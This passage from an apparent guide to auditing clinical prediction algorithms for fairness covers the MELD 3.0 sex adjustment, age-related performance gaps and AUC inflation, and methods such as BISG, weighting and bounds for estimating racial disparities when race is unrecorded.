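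There is a strong case for including a clearly defined sex field in an audit, and a second field for gender identity is compatible with it. An auditor who has both can compare patients by either attribute. If the data include only sex at birth, the audit groups trans men with other people recorded as female at birth, even if testosterone has changed the laboratory results that an algorithm uses.

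### How MELD put women at a disadvantage

MELD, the liver transplant score, disadvantaged women even when their recorded sex was correct. *Improving Liver Allocation* (Cafarella, 2022), a briefing for the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant rules, traces the problem to differences in muscle. Muscle produces creatinine, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman tends to have less creatinine than a man whose kidneys work equally badly. Because MELD uses creatinine, it underestimated her risk of dying and gave her fewer points, which lowered her priority for a liver.

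One study that Cafarella cites found that this cost women between 1 and 2.4 points on a scale from 6 to 40. A revised score, MELD 3.0, replaced the old one in July 2023:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 (137 − sodium) − 0.24 (137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine) + 6

Here ln is the natural logarithm, INR measures how slowly blood clots, and the other terms are blood test results. The formula treats creatinine below 1.0 mg/dL as 1.0 and creatinine above 3.0 as 3.0.

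Suppose a man and a woman have equally poor kidney function, but his creatinine is 1.5 and hers is 1.2. Both have an albumin of 2.5, and their other results are identical. Creatinine adds 9.31 × ln(1.5), or about 3.8 points, to his score and 9.31 × ln(1.2), or about 1.7 points, to hers. The 1.33 points the formula adds for women reduce the gap from about 2.1 points to about 0.75. If both had creatinine below 1.0, the formula would treat their levels as equal, and she would score 1.33 points higher.

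A single adjustment for sex can't fit every patient, because the difference it corrects for comes from muscle mass. The OPTN committee rejected muscle mass as an input because no objective measure of it is widely available. It also considered height, but sex was more closely linked to the risk of death, which MELD is meant to predict. Some commenters on the proposal objected that muscular women would gain points while men with little muscle would not.

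### Whether the revised score helped

Simulations had predicted that MELD 3.0 would equalise transplant rates. Three studies compared results before and after its adoption. Plasencia's *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (2025) covers everyone aged 12 or over on the waiting list. *MELD 3.0* (2025), an article from the Pittsburgh hospital system UPMC, summarises a study that followed newly listed adults for 90 days. In *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (2026), Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues measured survival over 180 days.

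| Measure | Women and men before | Women and men after | Change in gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people leaving the list who had received a liver from a deceased donor (Plasencia) | 59.5% and 65.1% | 65.8% and 67.7% | 5.6 to 1.9 |
| Transplant within 90 days (UPMC) | 46.0% and 51.7% | 50.6% and 53.8% | 5.7 to 3.2 |
| Survival for 90 days (UPMC) | 91.5% and 93.6% | 92.1% and 93.2% | 2.1 to 1.1 |
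| Survival for 180 days (Di Napoli and colleagues) | 92.9% and 93.9% | 92.3% and 92.8% | 1.0 to 0.5 |

All four gaps narrowed, yet Di Napoli and colleagues concluded that MELD 3.0 had failed to close the survival gap. A gap does remain, but their figures don't show that the new score had no effect. They emphasise that women had a 16% higher risk of death across the two periods, but that figure doesn't measure change between them. They also stopped following patients who left the list, including those who received a transplant, so the study could not count the deaths that transplants prevented.

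Plasencia found that women's transplant rate had become slightly higher than men's, whereas men still had the advantage in the UPMC figures. The two studies measured different things. Plasencia divided transplants by the time all candidates spent actively waiting, while the UPMC study covered only new candidates and excluded those granted special scores when they joined the list. Plasencia found no statistically significant change in the rate at which patients died or became too sick for a transplant.

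The gains may also have been temporary. *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0* (Tanaka, Shane and Lai, 2025) compared changes in women's and men's results among 60,159 candidates from February 2020 to September 2024. Before the revision, women's odds of a transplant were 14% lower than men's. Their odds rose by 36% relative to men's when the new score took effect, but this advantage had disappeared by the end of the study.

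Adjusting for height removed the difference in transplant rates between the sexes. Shorter people often need smaller livers, and extra MELD points don't change whether a donated liver fits. An audit of MELD should therefore compare predicted and actual deaths by sex to test the score, and transplant rates by both sex and height to test the wider system.

### Whether separate models for men and women help

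Some developers build a separate model for each sex. Rountree and colleagues found this in 6 of 23 papers on cardiovascular disease and 2 of 22 on COVID-19. Separate models can account for symptoms or test results that mean different things in men and women, but each model is trained on fewer patients.

In *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, Markus compared the two approaches using Dutch primary care records. The tasks were to predict hospital readmission within 30 days for 44,938 patients and dementia within five years for 30,985 people aged 55 to 84. Markus trained the models on three quarters of each group and tested them on the rest. Some models used LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and others used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The table shows the AUCs.

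| Task and method | Men, shared model | Men, separate model | Women, shared model | Women, separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, LASSO | 0.616 | 0.611 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Readmission, XGBoost | 0.623 | 0.627 | 0.631 | 0.628 |
| Dementia, LASSO | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.837 |
| Dementia, XGBoost | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.828 |

Separate models for men and women made little difference for readmission and were slightly worse for dementia. One likely reason is that dementia was rare. The reported rates imply that the training data included only about 270 men and 260 women who developed it.

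The shared models had similar AUCs for men and women, but their errors differed. Sensitivity and the false positive rate were both lower in women for readmission and higher in women for dementia. Separate models widened these gaps, especially for dementia.

Markus also reported the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. With the shared LASSO model for readmission, the score was 0.086 for women and 0.105 for men. Almost all of this difference arises because readmission was less common among women (9.8%) than men (12.2%). A model that simply gave every patient the average risk for their sex would score about 0.088 for women and 0.107 for men. An auditor should therefore compare calibration directly.

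The study used a single database, and Markus gave no confidence intervals, so separate models may still be useful for other diseases or larger datasets. Developers should test both approaches. Auditing by sex is worthwhile even when a model seems accurate. Sasseville and colleagues describe researchers who rebuilt models for predicting liver disease, achieved high accuracy, and then found that the models missed more cases in women.

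### Transgender and non-binary patients

An auditor can't identify transgender patients from a single M or F field. Some researchers infer gender from diagnosis codes and hormone prescriptions, but *When algorithms infer gender* warns that the codes often reflect reimbursement practices or outdated documentation standards. This method also misses people who have not sought treatment related to their gender.

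The liver transplant system records sex in two fields. OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation*, a guide for transplant centres, explains that OPTN renamed its "Gender" field "Birth sex" and added "Sex for Purposes of Adult MELD Calculation". The second field determines who receives the 1.33 points. Centres decide what to enter there after consulting the patient, and the guide suggests "Female" for a trans woman who takes feminising hormones and "Male" for a trans man who takes masculinising hormones.

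*Reply* (Duong, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a letter to a medical journal, used these fields to study 28,479 adults who joined the list between July 2023 and June 2025. The entries differed for 96 people, whom the researchers classified as transgender. Of these, 59% received a transplant, close to the 63% among other candidates. But the rate was 69% for the 51 trans women and 49% for the 45 trans men.

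Combining the two groups hid that difference, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The trans men also had lower MELD scores when they joined the list, so they may have been less ill. The group is so small that data entry mistakes could matter too. If staff had chosen the wrong option for one candidate in 1,000, that would account for about 28 of the 96. The method also misses transgender candidates whose two entries match, and neither field has a non-binary option.

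Hormone therapy can also affect the score. In *Reply to*, their response to that letter, Tejedor, Selzner and Berenguer (2026) cite research in which trans men's creatinine rose by 0.15 mg/dL after a year of hormone therapy, which does not necessarily mean their kidneys were working less well. For a trans man with an albumin of 2.5, a rise from 1.0 to 1.15 adds 1.3 MELD points, almost exactly offsetting the 1.33 he loses when his centre enters "Male". If his creatinine rises from 0.7 to 0.85 instead, the formula treats both values as 1.0, so the rise does not offset any of that loss.

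An auditor does not need a large sample to check whether the recorded sex affects the care of transgender and non-binary patients. If an algorithm takes sex as an input, the auditor can run it twice for each of these patients, once with M and once with F. The choice of entry affects a patient's care only if the two recommendations differ. In that case, a clinician should decide which entry suits the purpose, or whether the algorithm needs a different input.

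An organ or a measurement is often a better input than recorded sex. A tool for cervical cancer should cover everyone who has a cervix, and a record of which organs a patient has identifies these people more reliably than a sex field. To estimate kidney function, a hospital could use cystatin C, a blood marker that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. The OPTN committee rejected cystatin C for MELD because too few patients had the test, but a single hospital might be able to offer it.

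Sensitivity will rarely be informative for such small groups. If 0.5% of the patients with sepsis in the hypothetical hospital described earlier were transgender or non-binary, there would be about ten cases a year. Clinicians could review all ten, checking whether the alert used a suitable laboratory range and whether staff had changed the sex field so that the system would accept a test order or a bill. Interviews with patients could reveal problems that the records don't show, such as patients avoiding the hospital or withholding information from staff.

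When a group has so few patients, even a table without names can reveal who someone is. Patients should be able to decline to give their gender identity, and only the auditors should see the linked data. The auditors can analyse trans men, trans women and non-binary patients separately, then describe the problems they find without publishing the counts for each group.

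## Testing by age, and separating age from other attributes

Unlike race or gender identity, age appears on almost every patient's record. It also predicts most illnesses, so it is a proper input to many clinical algorithms. UTICalc, for example, estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in children aged 2 to 23 months with a fever. Its developers removed race in 2022 but kept an input for whether the child is under 12 months old (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, 2026).

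Age is a legally protected attribute, but a difference in predicted risk between ages is not in itself a fault. A 75-year-old should usually have a higher predicted risk of a heart attack than a 35-year-old. The auditor needs to check whether the predictions are equally accurate for both age groups. Age also complicates comparisons by other attributes, because two racial groups at the same hospital may differ in age.

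### Age bands and curves

Age is continuous, so the auditor has to decide where to divide it. The best places are where clinicians change what they do or the algorithm changes how it works. For UTICalc, the dividing age is 12 months. SPARRA, the Scottish score for emergency admissions, uses separate models for children under 16 and people aged 75 or over (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024, *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*). An auditor should test SPARRA on each side of those boundaries.

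Wide age bands can hide poor performance at some ages. Suppose an algorithm's sensitivity is 85% for patients aged 65 to 79 and 55% for those aged 80 or over. If a fifth of the ill patients are in the older group, the sensitivity for a single "65 and over" band will be 79%.

An auditor can avoid this by estimating error rates as a curve over age rather than in bands. The auditor fits a regression to the patients who have the disease, using a flexible function of age, such as a spline, to predict whether the algorithm flagged them. This estimates sensitivity at every age. Repeating it with patients without the disease gives the false positive rate. The confidence interval widens at the youngest and oldest ages, where there are few patients, so a sudden turn at either end may be due to chance. Bands are still useful for reporting the number of missed cases.

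### Testing in children

The word "paediatric" needs checking because, as Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues explain in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026), the FDA's device centre applies it to everyone under 22, whereas its drug centre stops at 16. They found 116 AI devices whose labels included people under 22, but 74 of those were specifically for people aged 18 or over.

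Few AI devices are labeled for patients under 18. Of the 952 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024, 42 (4.4%) had labels that specified ages under 18, and only five were exclusively for children. Another 102 had general labels such as "all ages". Including them would raise the share to 15%, but none of these 102 listed a registered clinical trial that could show whether the manufacturer had included children. Another 565 devices had labels that did not mention age.

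Children are also scarce in the data that developers use. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026) reports that they made up 1.2% of patients of known age in public medical imaging datasets (6,026 of 512,608). Children have fewer scans than adults, so their share of imaging examinations is a fairer comparison than their 22% share of the US population, which the hospital uses. An earlier version of the study, *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025), reports that children account for about 4% of imaging examinations at seven US health systems.

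Erdman's team trained models to recognise an enlarged heart, using four collections of chest X-rays mainly from adults. They then ran the models on X-rays of healthy children aged 10 or under, so every flag was a false alarm. The false positive rate rose as age fell, with a correlation of −0.93, and was highest below age 2. A young child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, so a model trained on adults can classify a normal heart as enlarged. Matching the contrast of the images did not solve the problem. Because all the children were healthy, the experiment could not measure how many enlarged hearts the models would miss.

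A commercial tool made for adults showed a similar pattern. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025) tested it on 958 children. The tool's sensitivity was 88% at ages 2 to 6 and 86% at ages 7 to 14, but its false positive rate was 26% in the younger group and 10% in the older one. An auditor who compared only sensitivity would have missed the difference in false positives. The study included no children under 2, the group in which Erdman and colleagues found the most false alarms.

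Some tools may work about equally well in children and adults. *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection* (2025) found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity between the two groups for either tool. However, it combined 195 patients aged 2 to 17 into one group, so it could have missed a problem confined to toddlers. A hospital without evidence for an age range can restrict the tool to older patients until it has some.

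### Testing in the oldest patients

Developers often have little data on very old patients too. *Managing Hypercholesterolemia in Adults Older Than 75 years* (2025), a clinical consensus statement, reports this for several cardiovascular risk scores. *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction in Older Adults* (2025), a review, notes that researchers validated most such scores on middle-aged and older adults together.

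*One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency using German ambulance records. Among patients over 85, the model recognised 44% of those in the second most urgent category, compared with 53% for all ages. In the most urgent category, it did slightly better for the over-85s, at 88% compared with 86%. It did worse for children in both categories, recognising 40% in the second most urgent and 78% in the most urgent. These figures are rough, because a manual check found that about 30% of the triage labels were wrong.

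The model also performed poorly for patients whose age was missing, recognising only 67% of those in the most urgent category. An audit should report these patients as a separate group, since staff may be least likely to record the age of someone who arrives unconscious or alone.

An algorithm can miss disease more often in younger patients than in older ones. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* (2026) describes a model that detects obstructive lung disease from chest X-rays. Its sensitivity was 30% at ages 18 to 44 and 76% at ages 65 to 74, and its false positive rates were 8% and about 40%, respectively. A single cut-off can produce this pattern when younger patients tend to have lower scores.

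A single cut-off can also make sensitivity uninformative for older patients. In England and Wales, guidelines recommend offering statins to people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 10%. Almost everyone eventually reaches that threshold because of age alone. Sensitivity then approaches 100%, but so does the false positive rate, so the auditor has to rely on calibration.

Calibration at these ages depends on how the auditor treats deaths from other causes. Suppose a group of 80-year-olds has 4 cases of cardiovascular disease and 8 deaths from other causes per 100 person-years. If nobody died of other causes, 33% would develop cardiovascular disease within ten years. With those deaths included, only 23% would, because many people would die before developing it.

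Standard survival models predict the 33% because they treat people who die of other causes as if they had left the study and still had the same future risk as everyone else. Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022) found in *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* that QRISK3, the score recommended in England and Wales, overestimated risk in older people for this reason. An auditor who calculated the observed rate with the same assumption would also get 33% and find nothing wrong. The Aalen–Johansen estimator, which Livingstone and colleagues used, accounts for deaths from other causes and would give 23%.

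### How age can inflate AUC

Age can also make an algorithm seem better at ranking patients than it is. In an invented example, 1% of 1,000 younger patients and 20% of 1,000 older patients have the outcome, and the score is based only on the patient's age band.

The table lists every pair of one patient with the outcome and one without it. In the AUC, a tie counts as half a correct ranking.

| Patient with the outcome | Patient without it | Number of pairs | Result |
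|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Younger | 200 × 990 = 198,000 | Correct |
| Older | Older | 200 × 800 = 160,000 | Tie |
| Younger | Younger | 10 × 990 = 9,900 | Tie |
| Younger | Older | 10 × 800 = 8,000 | Wrong |

The AUC is (198,000 + 169,900 / 2) / 375,900, or 0.75, but it is 0.5 within each age band. The score would not help a doctor decide which of two 80-year-olds needs treatment.

QRISK3 uses many inputs besides age, but its results show the same effect. Livingstone and colleagues tested the score on 968,257 people. The table gives its C-statistic, a version of AUC for studies that follow people over time.

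| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 25–44 | 0.765 | 0.740 |
| 45–64 | 0.708 | 0.679 |
| 65–74 | 0.641 | 0.606 |
| 75–84 | 0.613 | 0.590 |
| All ages | 0.863 | 0.832 |

The overall figure is higher than the figure for any age band because it includes many easy comparisons between young and old people. It is also a poor guide to whether a new score is an improvement. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (2024) reports overall figures of 0.864 for a newer score, QR4, and 0.862 for QRISK3 among women in England. Those figures cannot show whether QR4 is better at ranking women of the same age.

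A low AUC in the oldest band does not prove that a model is faulty. Nearly everyone aged 75 to 84 has a fairly high risk, so they are hard to rank even with accurate predictions. Livingstone and colleagues developed a score called CRISK-CCI that allows for other illnesses and deaths from other causes. Its calibration was excellent in older women, but its C-statistic for those aged 75 to 84 was 0.616, almost the same as QRISK3's.

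The age range of a sample affects its AUC. In *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* (2026), excluding people under 40 lowered the AUC of PREVENT from 0.77 to 0.73 and that of an older set of equations from 0.71 to 0.67. The full sample had only 55 cardiovascular deaths, so the size of the change is uncertain. A racial group with a wide range of ages could therefore have a higher AUC than a group of mostly older people, even if the algorithm ranked patients of the same age equally well in both.

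An auditor can avoid this by comparing only patients of similar age and averaging the results. *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data* (2014) covers such methods. In the invented example, the age-adjusted AUC would be 0.5.

### When age explains a gap between racial groups

An age difference between two racial groups can also create a gap in sensitivity. In this invented example, an algorithm works equally well for both groups at any given age, but group A's ill patients are older.

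| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients under 65, flagged | 270 of 300 (90%) | 630 of 700 (90%) |
| Ill patients 65 or over, flagged | 420 of 700 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| All ill patients, flagged | 690 of 1,000 (69%) | 810 of 1,000 (81%) |

The gap of 12 percentage points is due entirely to age. To adjust for age, the auditor applies the same age mix to both groups. If half of the ill patients in each group were 65 or over, sensitivity would be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60%, or 75%, in both.

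Age differences rarely explain a real performance gap completely. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied a dataset in which Black patients were 5 to 8 years younger on average than White and Asian patients. They resampled the test images so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. This removed the racial gap in identifying X-rays with no abnormality, but not the gap in detecting fluid around the lungs. Because they balanced age and disease rates together, the results do not show how much of the change was due to age alone. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) also found significant gaps after balancing age, race and disease rates.

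Adjustment can also widen a gap. Thoma and colleagues calculated the share of people with low SPARRA scores who had an emergency admission or died within a year. This share was higher on the mainland than on the islands, and the gap grew after adjustment for age, sex and deprivation. Islanders were about four years older on average, which may have hidden part of the difference. The gap between urban and rural areas shrank after the same adjustment.

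### When to adjust for age

An auditor should report the unadjusted result first, because it shows which patients the algorithm misses. In the invented example, it misses 310 of every 1,000 ill patients in group A and 190 of every 1,000 in group B. Age explains the difference, but that doesn't make the patients in group A any better off.

The adjusted result suggests that the remedy here is to improve the algorithm for older patients of every race. If sensitivity for patients aged 65 or over rose from 60% to 85%, overall sensitivity would rise to 86.5% in group A and 88.5% in group B, reducing the gap from 12 percentage points to 2. If a gap had remained after adjustment, the auditor would have needed to look for another cause, such as a sensor that works less well on dark skin.

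*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) explains why some gaps between groups would persist even with the best possible model. It uses causal diagrams to show how groups can differ and, for each kind of difference, which comparison should make the gap disappear.

| How the groups differ | Example | Comparison that should remove the gap |
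|---|---|---|
| In their inputs, although patients with the same inputs have the same risk | One group is older | Patients with the same inputs |
| In how common the disease is, although ill patients look alike in both groups | One group has more exposure to an infection | Patients with the same outcome, if the model does not use group membership |
| In how the disease appears | Older patients have infections without fever | Patients with the same predicted risk, if predictions are as accurate as possible for each group |

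Only in the second case should an auditor expect equal sensitivity without any adjustment. Pfohl and colleagues therefore argue that equal performance is an unreliable test of fairness, and they recommend a weighted comparison alongside the usual one. The auditor gives more weight to some patients in the whole sample so that its mix of ages, or of another variable, matches that of one group. The auditor then calculates:

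unexplained gap = group's result − weighted result for everyone

In the invented example, giving older patients 70% of the weight produces a sensitivity of 69%, the same as group A's, so the unexplained gap is zero.

The result can be zero even when the algorithm is not good enough. The algorithm might miss many older patients because its training data included too few of them, and the weighted comparison would still attribute the whole gap to age. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for models that fit the data poorly. Their experiments used simulated data and US census surveys, so they do not show how often the problem arises in hospitals.

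The data can also mislead if some patients are missing from it. Suppose group A looks older because its younger members cannot afford to see a doctor. Neither the unadjusted nor the adjusted result would show how the algorithm would work for those missing patients. The auditor should avoid adjusting for anything that could be part of the problem, such as how complete a patient's records are. If a group has sparse records because it has had less access to care, that adjustment would hide the harm the audit is meant to find.

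Even when a gap is real, Thoma and colleagues argue against changing a score simply to equalise error rates. If a score is well calibrated in every group and a clinic can help only a fixed number of people, choosing those with the highest scores will include the most people who would otherwise have an emergency admission. That argument is sound if the aim is to find as many future admissions as possible, but weaker if some patients would benefit more from help than others with the same risk, as a 40-year-old might compared with an 85-year-old already receiving care at home.

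## Estimating group differences when the attribute is missing

Race, unlike age, is often missing from patients' records, as it was in 87% of cases in Anterior's audit. An auditor who still wants to compare racial groups has six options, which the table lists in a sensible order of preference. It uses sensitivity as the measure to compare across groups.

| Option | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Ask the patients | Patients who answer resemble those who don't |
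| Link to another record that contains the answer | The link finds the right person, and both sources define the groups in the same way |
| Audit only patients with an entry | Within each group, the algorithm flags the same share of ill patients with and without an entry |
| Impute the missing entries from the rest of the record | Among patients with similar records, those with and without an entry have the same racial mix |
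| Infer race from name and address | Census data describe the hospital's patients well, and errors in the inferred race are unrelated to the algorithm's results |
| Report bounds | The auditor knows the size of each group, but not which patients belong to it |

Bounds require the weakest assumptions, but they come last because they are often too wide to be useful. An auditor can report them alongside any other estimate.

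### Asking, linking and imputing

An auditor can obtain self-reported race by asking patients or linking records, but both can be slow. *Heuristic Algorithms for Assigning Hispanic Ethnicity* cites a large US health plan that, after four years of trying, had obtained race or ethnicity for only a third of its members. An audit needs far fewer answers, because the auditor can contact a sample of patients who had the disease. But patients who died can't reply, and they may include many of the cases the algorithm missed.

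For the census comparison described earlier, Ouyang and colleagues used a Census Bureau system that matched 97.7% of patients to an anonymous identifier by details such as Social Security number, name and date of birth. Federal law allows these links only for statistical purposes, so a hospital could not copy the census answers into its charts. Linking to an insurer's records or a vaccine registry may be easier.

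The simplest option is to audit only patients whose records include the attribute, which assumes that the results also apply to the other patients. The auditor can partly check this assumption by comparing the algorithm's overall sensitivity in the two groups. If it differs, the results probably don't apply to everyone.

The auditor can impute race by building a model on patients whose race is recorded, using other data such as language and clinic to predict it. Multiple imputation fills in each missing value several times, drawing at random from the predicted probabilities, and combines the results. The model should include the outcome and whether the algorithm flagged the patient, because leaving them out tends to shrink any estimated gap between groups. Imputation fails if people in one group are more likely to leave the question blank than otherwise similar people in another group.

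Organisations often combine these methods. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care* used data from a Massachusetts insurer that had self-reported race and ethnicity for 19% of members. The researchers imputed these for the other 81% from names, addresses and other sources, including the state vaccine registry.

### Inferring race from a name and address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) is the standard American method for estimating race from a name and address. It combines census data on the racial mix of people with each surname and on where members of each group live:

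P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / the sum of this product over all races

In an invented example, half the people with a patient's surname are Black, and a Black person is four times as likely as anyone else to live in the patient's neighbourhood.

| Invented example | Share of people with the surname | Relative chance of living there | Product | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
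| Black | 50% | 4 | 2.00 | 80% |
| White | 45% | 1 | 0.45 | 18% |
| Other | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 2% |

The products add up to 2.5, and dividing each by 2.5 gives the probabilities in the last column.

The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated within each racial group, which isn't quite true. Vietnamese and Indian Americans, for example, both count as Asian but tend to have different surnames and live in different neighbourhoods. A later version, BIFSG, also uses first names.

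BISG's accuracy varies greatly between groups. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) cites AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for distinguishing each of four groups from everyone else: White, Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander people. The AUC was only 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) found a similar range using BIFSG with primary care records, from 0.94 for Hispanic patients to 0.68 for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

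The 2010 surname tables combine Asians and Pacific Islanders, so BISG based on them cannot separate the two. The 2020 tables in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), released in April, cover 156,621 last names and 53,615 first names, each held by at least 100 people. An auditor should check which tables the software uses and how they define the groups.

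For people with rarer surnames, standard BISG has to rely on the neighbourhood alone. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the surname tables with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. Software then estimates how closely other names resemble those on each list. The method can therefore infer membership of groups that the census tables don't cover, including in other countries.

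### How inferred race distorts a gap

An auditor can use BISG probabilities in two ways, both of which can misestimate the difference between groups. One is to assign each patient their most likely race, so the patient in the example would count as Black. The other is to weight each patient by the probabilities, so the same patient would count as 0.8 of a Black patient, 0.18 of a White patient and 0.02 of a patient of another race.

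*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The neighbourhoods are equal in size, and the advantaged group makes up 70% of the rich one and 30% of the poor one. The lender therefore approves 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the other group, a gap of 40 percentage points. An analyst who assigns everyone the most likely race for their neighbourhood would find a gap of 100 points.

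The next table applies the same idea to sensitivity, with invented numbers. Northside has 70 White and 30 Black patients with a disease, and Southside has 30 White and 70 Black patients. The auditor knows these proportions but not each patient's race. The gap is the sensitivity for White patients minus that for Black patients, in percentage points.

| Invented situation | True gap | Gap using likeliest race | Gap using weights |
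|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm flags 90% of patients in Northside and 60% in Southside, whatever their race | 12 | 30 | 12 |
| It flags 90% of White patients and 60% of Black patients in both places | 30 | 12 | 5 |
| It flags 80% of White and 90% of Black patients in Northside, and 50% and 60% in Southside | 2 | 26 | 10 |

In the first situation, the likeliest-race method treats a difference between places as a difference between races. Weighting gives the right answer because race makes no difference within either place. In the second, both methods mix White and Black patients, so they underestimate the gap. In the third, Black patients do better than their White neighbours, but more of them live where the algorithm works badly, and both methods overestimate the gap.

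Chen and colleagues proved that weighting has only one source of error, apart from any inaccuracy in the probabilities themselves:

error in a group's result = −(average covariance between group membership and being flagged, among people with the same name and place) / (group's share of patients)

In the second situation, the covariance for White patients is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.063, in both places. White patients make up half the total, so their estimated sensitivity is 12.6 points too low. The estimate for Black patients is 12.6 points too high, which reduces the estimated gap from 30 points to about 5.

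Weighting understates a gap when the disadvantaged group also does worse than other people with similar names and addresses, and overstates it when the group does better. The direction of the error is harder to predict when each person is labeled with their likeliest race. Differences between places usually raise the estimated gap, while mixing people of different races within a place can raise or lower it. Chasalow and colleagues show that within a single place, labels always make a real gap look smaller if some labels are wrong and surname has no separate link to the result.

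Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications that recorded the applicant's race. They inferred race from address alone, because the data had no names. Labelling each applicant with their likeliest race overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each race understated them. Labelling only applicants whose likeliest race had a probability above 90% increased the overestimate and excluded 63% of applicants.

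Weighting is the better default for an audit because the auditor can reason about the direction of its error. If an algorithm works worse for Black patients than for their White neighbours, weighting will tend to understate the disparity. This error can be large. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites small-business loan data in which weighting with BISG gave an approval gap of 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 points when researchers inferred race from images.

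### Correcting the estimate

A method called BIRDiE uses differences between surnames to correct the estimated gap. Suppose that ill patients in one neighbourhood have one of two surnames. Those with the first are 20% Black, and the algorithm flags 84% of them. Those with the second are 80% Black, and it flags 66%. Sensitivity is 18 points lower where the share of Black patients is 60 points higher, so the estimated gap between 0% and 100% Black is 30 points. With equal numbers of patients for each surname, weighting would give a gap of only 11 points.

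*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) states that this correction requires surname to be unrelated to the result among people of the same race and place who are alike in the other recorded characteristics. Weighting instead requires race to be unrelated to the result among people with the same surname and place, which rules out many of the racial differences an audit is meant to find. BIRDiE's assumption is often more plausible, but it could fail if surnames distinguish Chinese from Vietnamese patients and the algorithm works better for one of these groups.

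Wastvedt and colleagues instead calculate how much the estimate could change if the probabilities were wrong. In an invented example, an algorithm misses 20 of 100 ill patients. The average BISG probability of belonging to a small group is 12% among the missed patients and 9% among the other 80. Weighting patients by these probabilities gives 2.4 missed patients out of 9.6 in the group, a miss rate of 25%. If the group's true share of missed patients were 14%, the rate would be 2.8 out of 10, or 28%. If it were 10%, the rate would be 2 out of 9.2, or 22%. The auditor can report the range of 22% to 28%.

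Errors of this kind are likely when a disease is more common in one group, because BISG estimates probabilities for residents in general, not for people with the disease. For example, if a disease is twice as common among Black people as among others, someone with a 50% BISG probability of being Black has a 67% probability if they have the disease.

Wastvedt and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts osteoporosis in women on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, using a test sample of 100,000 observations. The method produced a range for each group under different assumptions, rather than a single corrected gap. When errors in inferred race were unrelated to the model's mistakes, some differences in false positive rates remained even if the errors in inferred race were large. In the worst case, where the two kinds of error were perfectly correlated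 and the race probabilities gave group sizes that were off by 20%, the ranges for all four groups overlapped.

The researchers considered errors of 20% extreme and thought a strong correlation unlikely, so some of the differences are probably real. They left out multiracial women and Asian American or Pacific Islander women because they lacked accurate osteoporosis rates for these groups. An auditor could replace some of these assumptions with data by asking a sample of missed and detected patients for their race and comparing the answers with the BISG probabilities.

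### Reporting bounds

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proved that without further assumptions, name and address data usually cannot determine the exact gap between groups, however many patients the data include. The auditor can still calculate the smallest and largest gaps consistent with the data.

Suppose 100 ill patients share a surname and neighbourhood, and 60 of them are Black. The algorithm flags 70 of the 100. At least 30 of those 70 must be Black, because only 40 patients are not, and at most 60 can be. Sensitivity for Black patients is therefore between 50% and 100%. In general, for *N* ill patients of whom *B* are Black and *F* are flagged:

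max(0, *B* + *F* − *N*) ≤ number of Black patients flagged ≤ min(*B*, *F*)

If 98 of the 100 patients were Black, the range would shrink to between 69% and 71%. Bounds are therefore most useful when the available data predict either race or the algorithm's results well.

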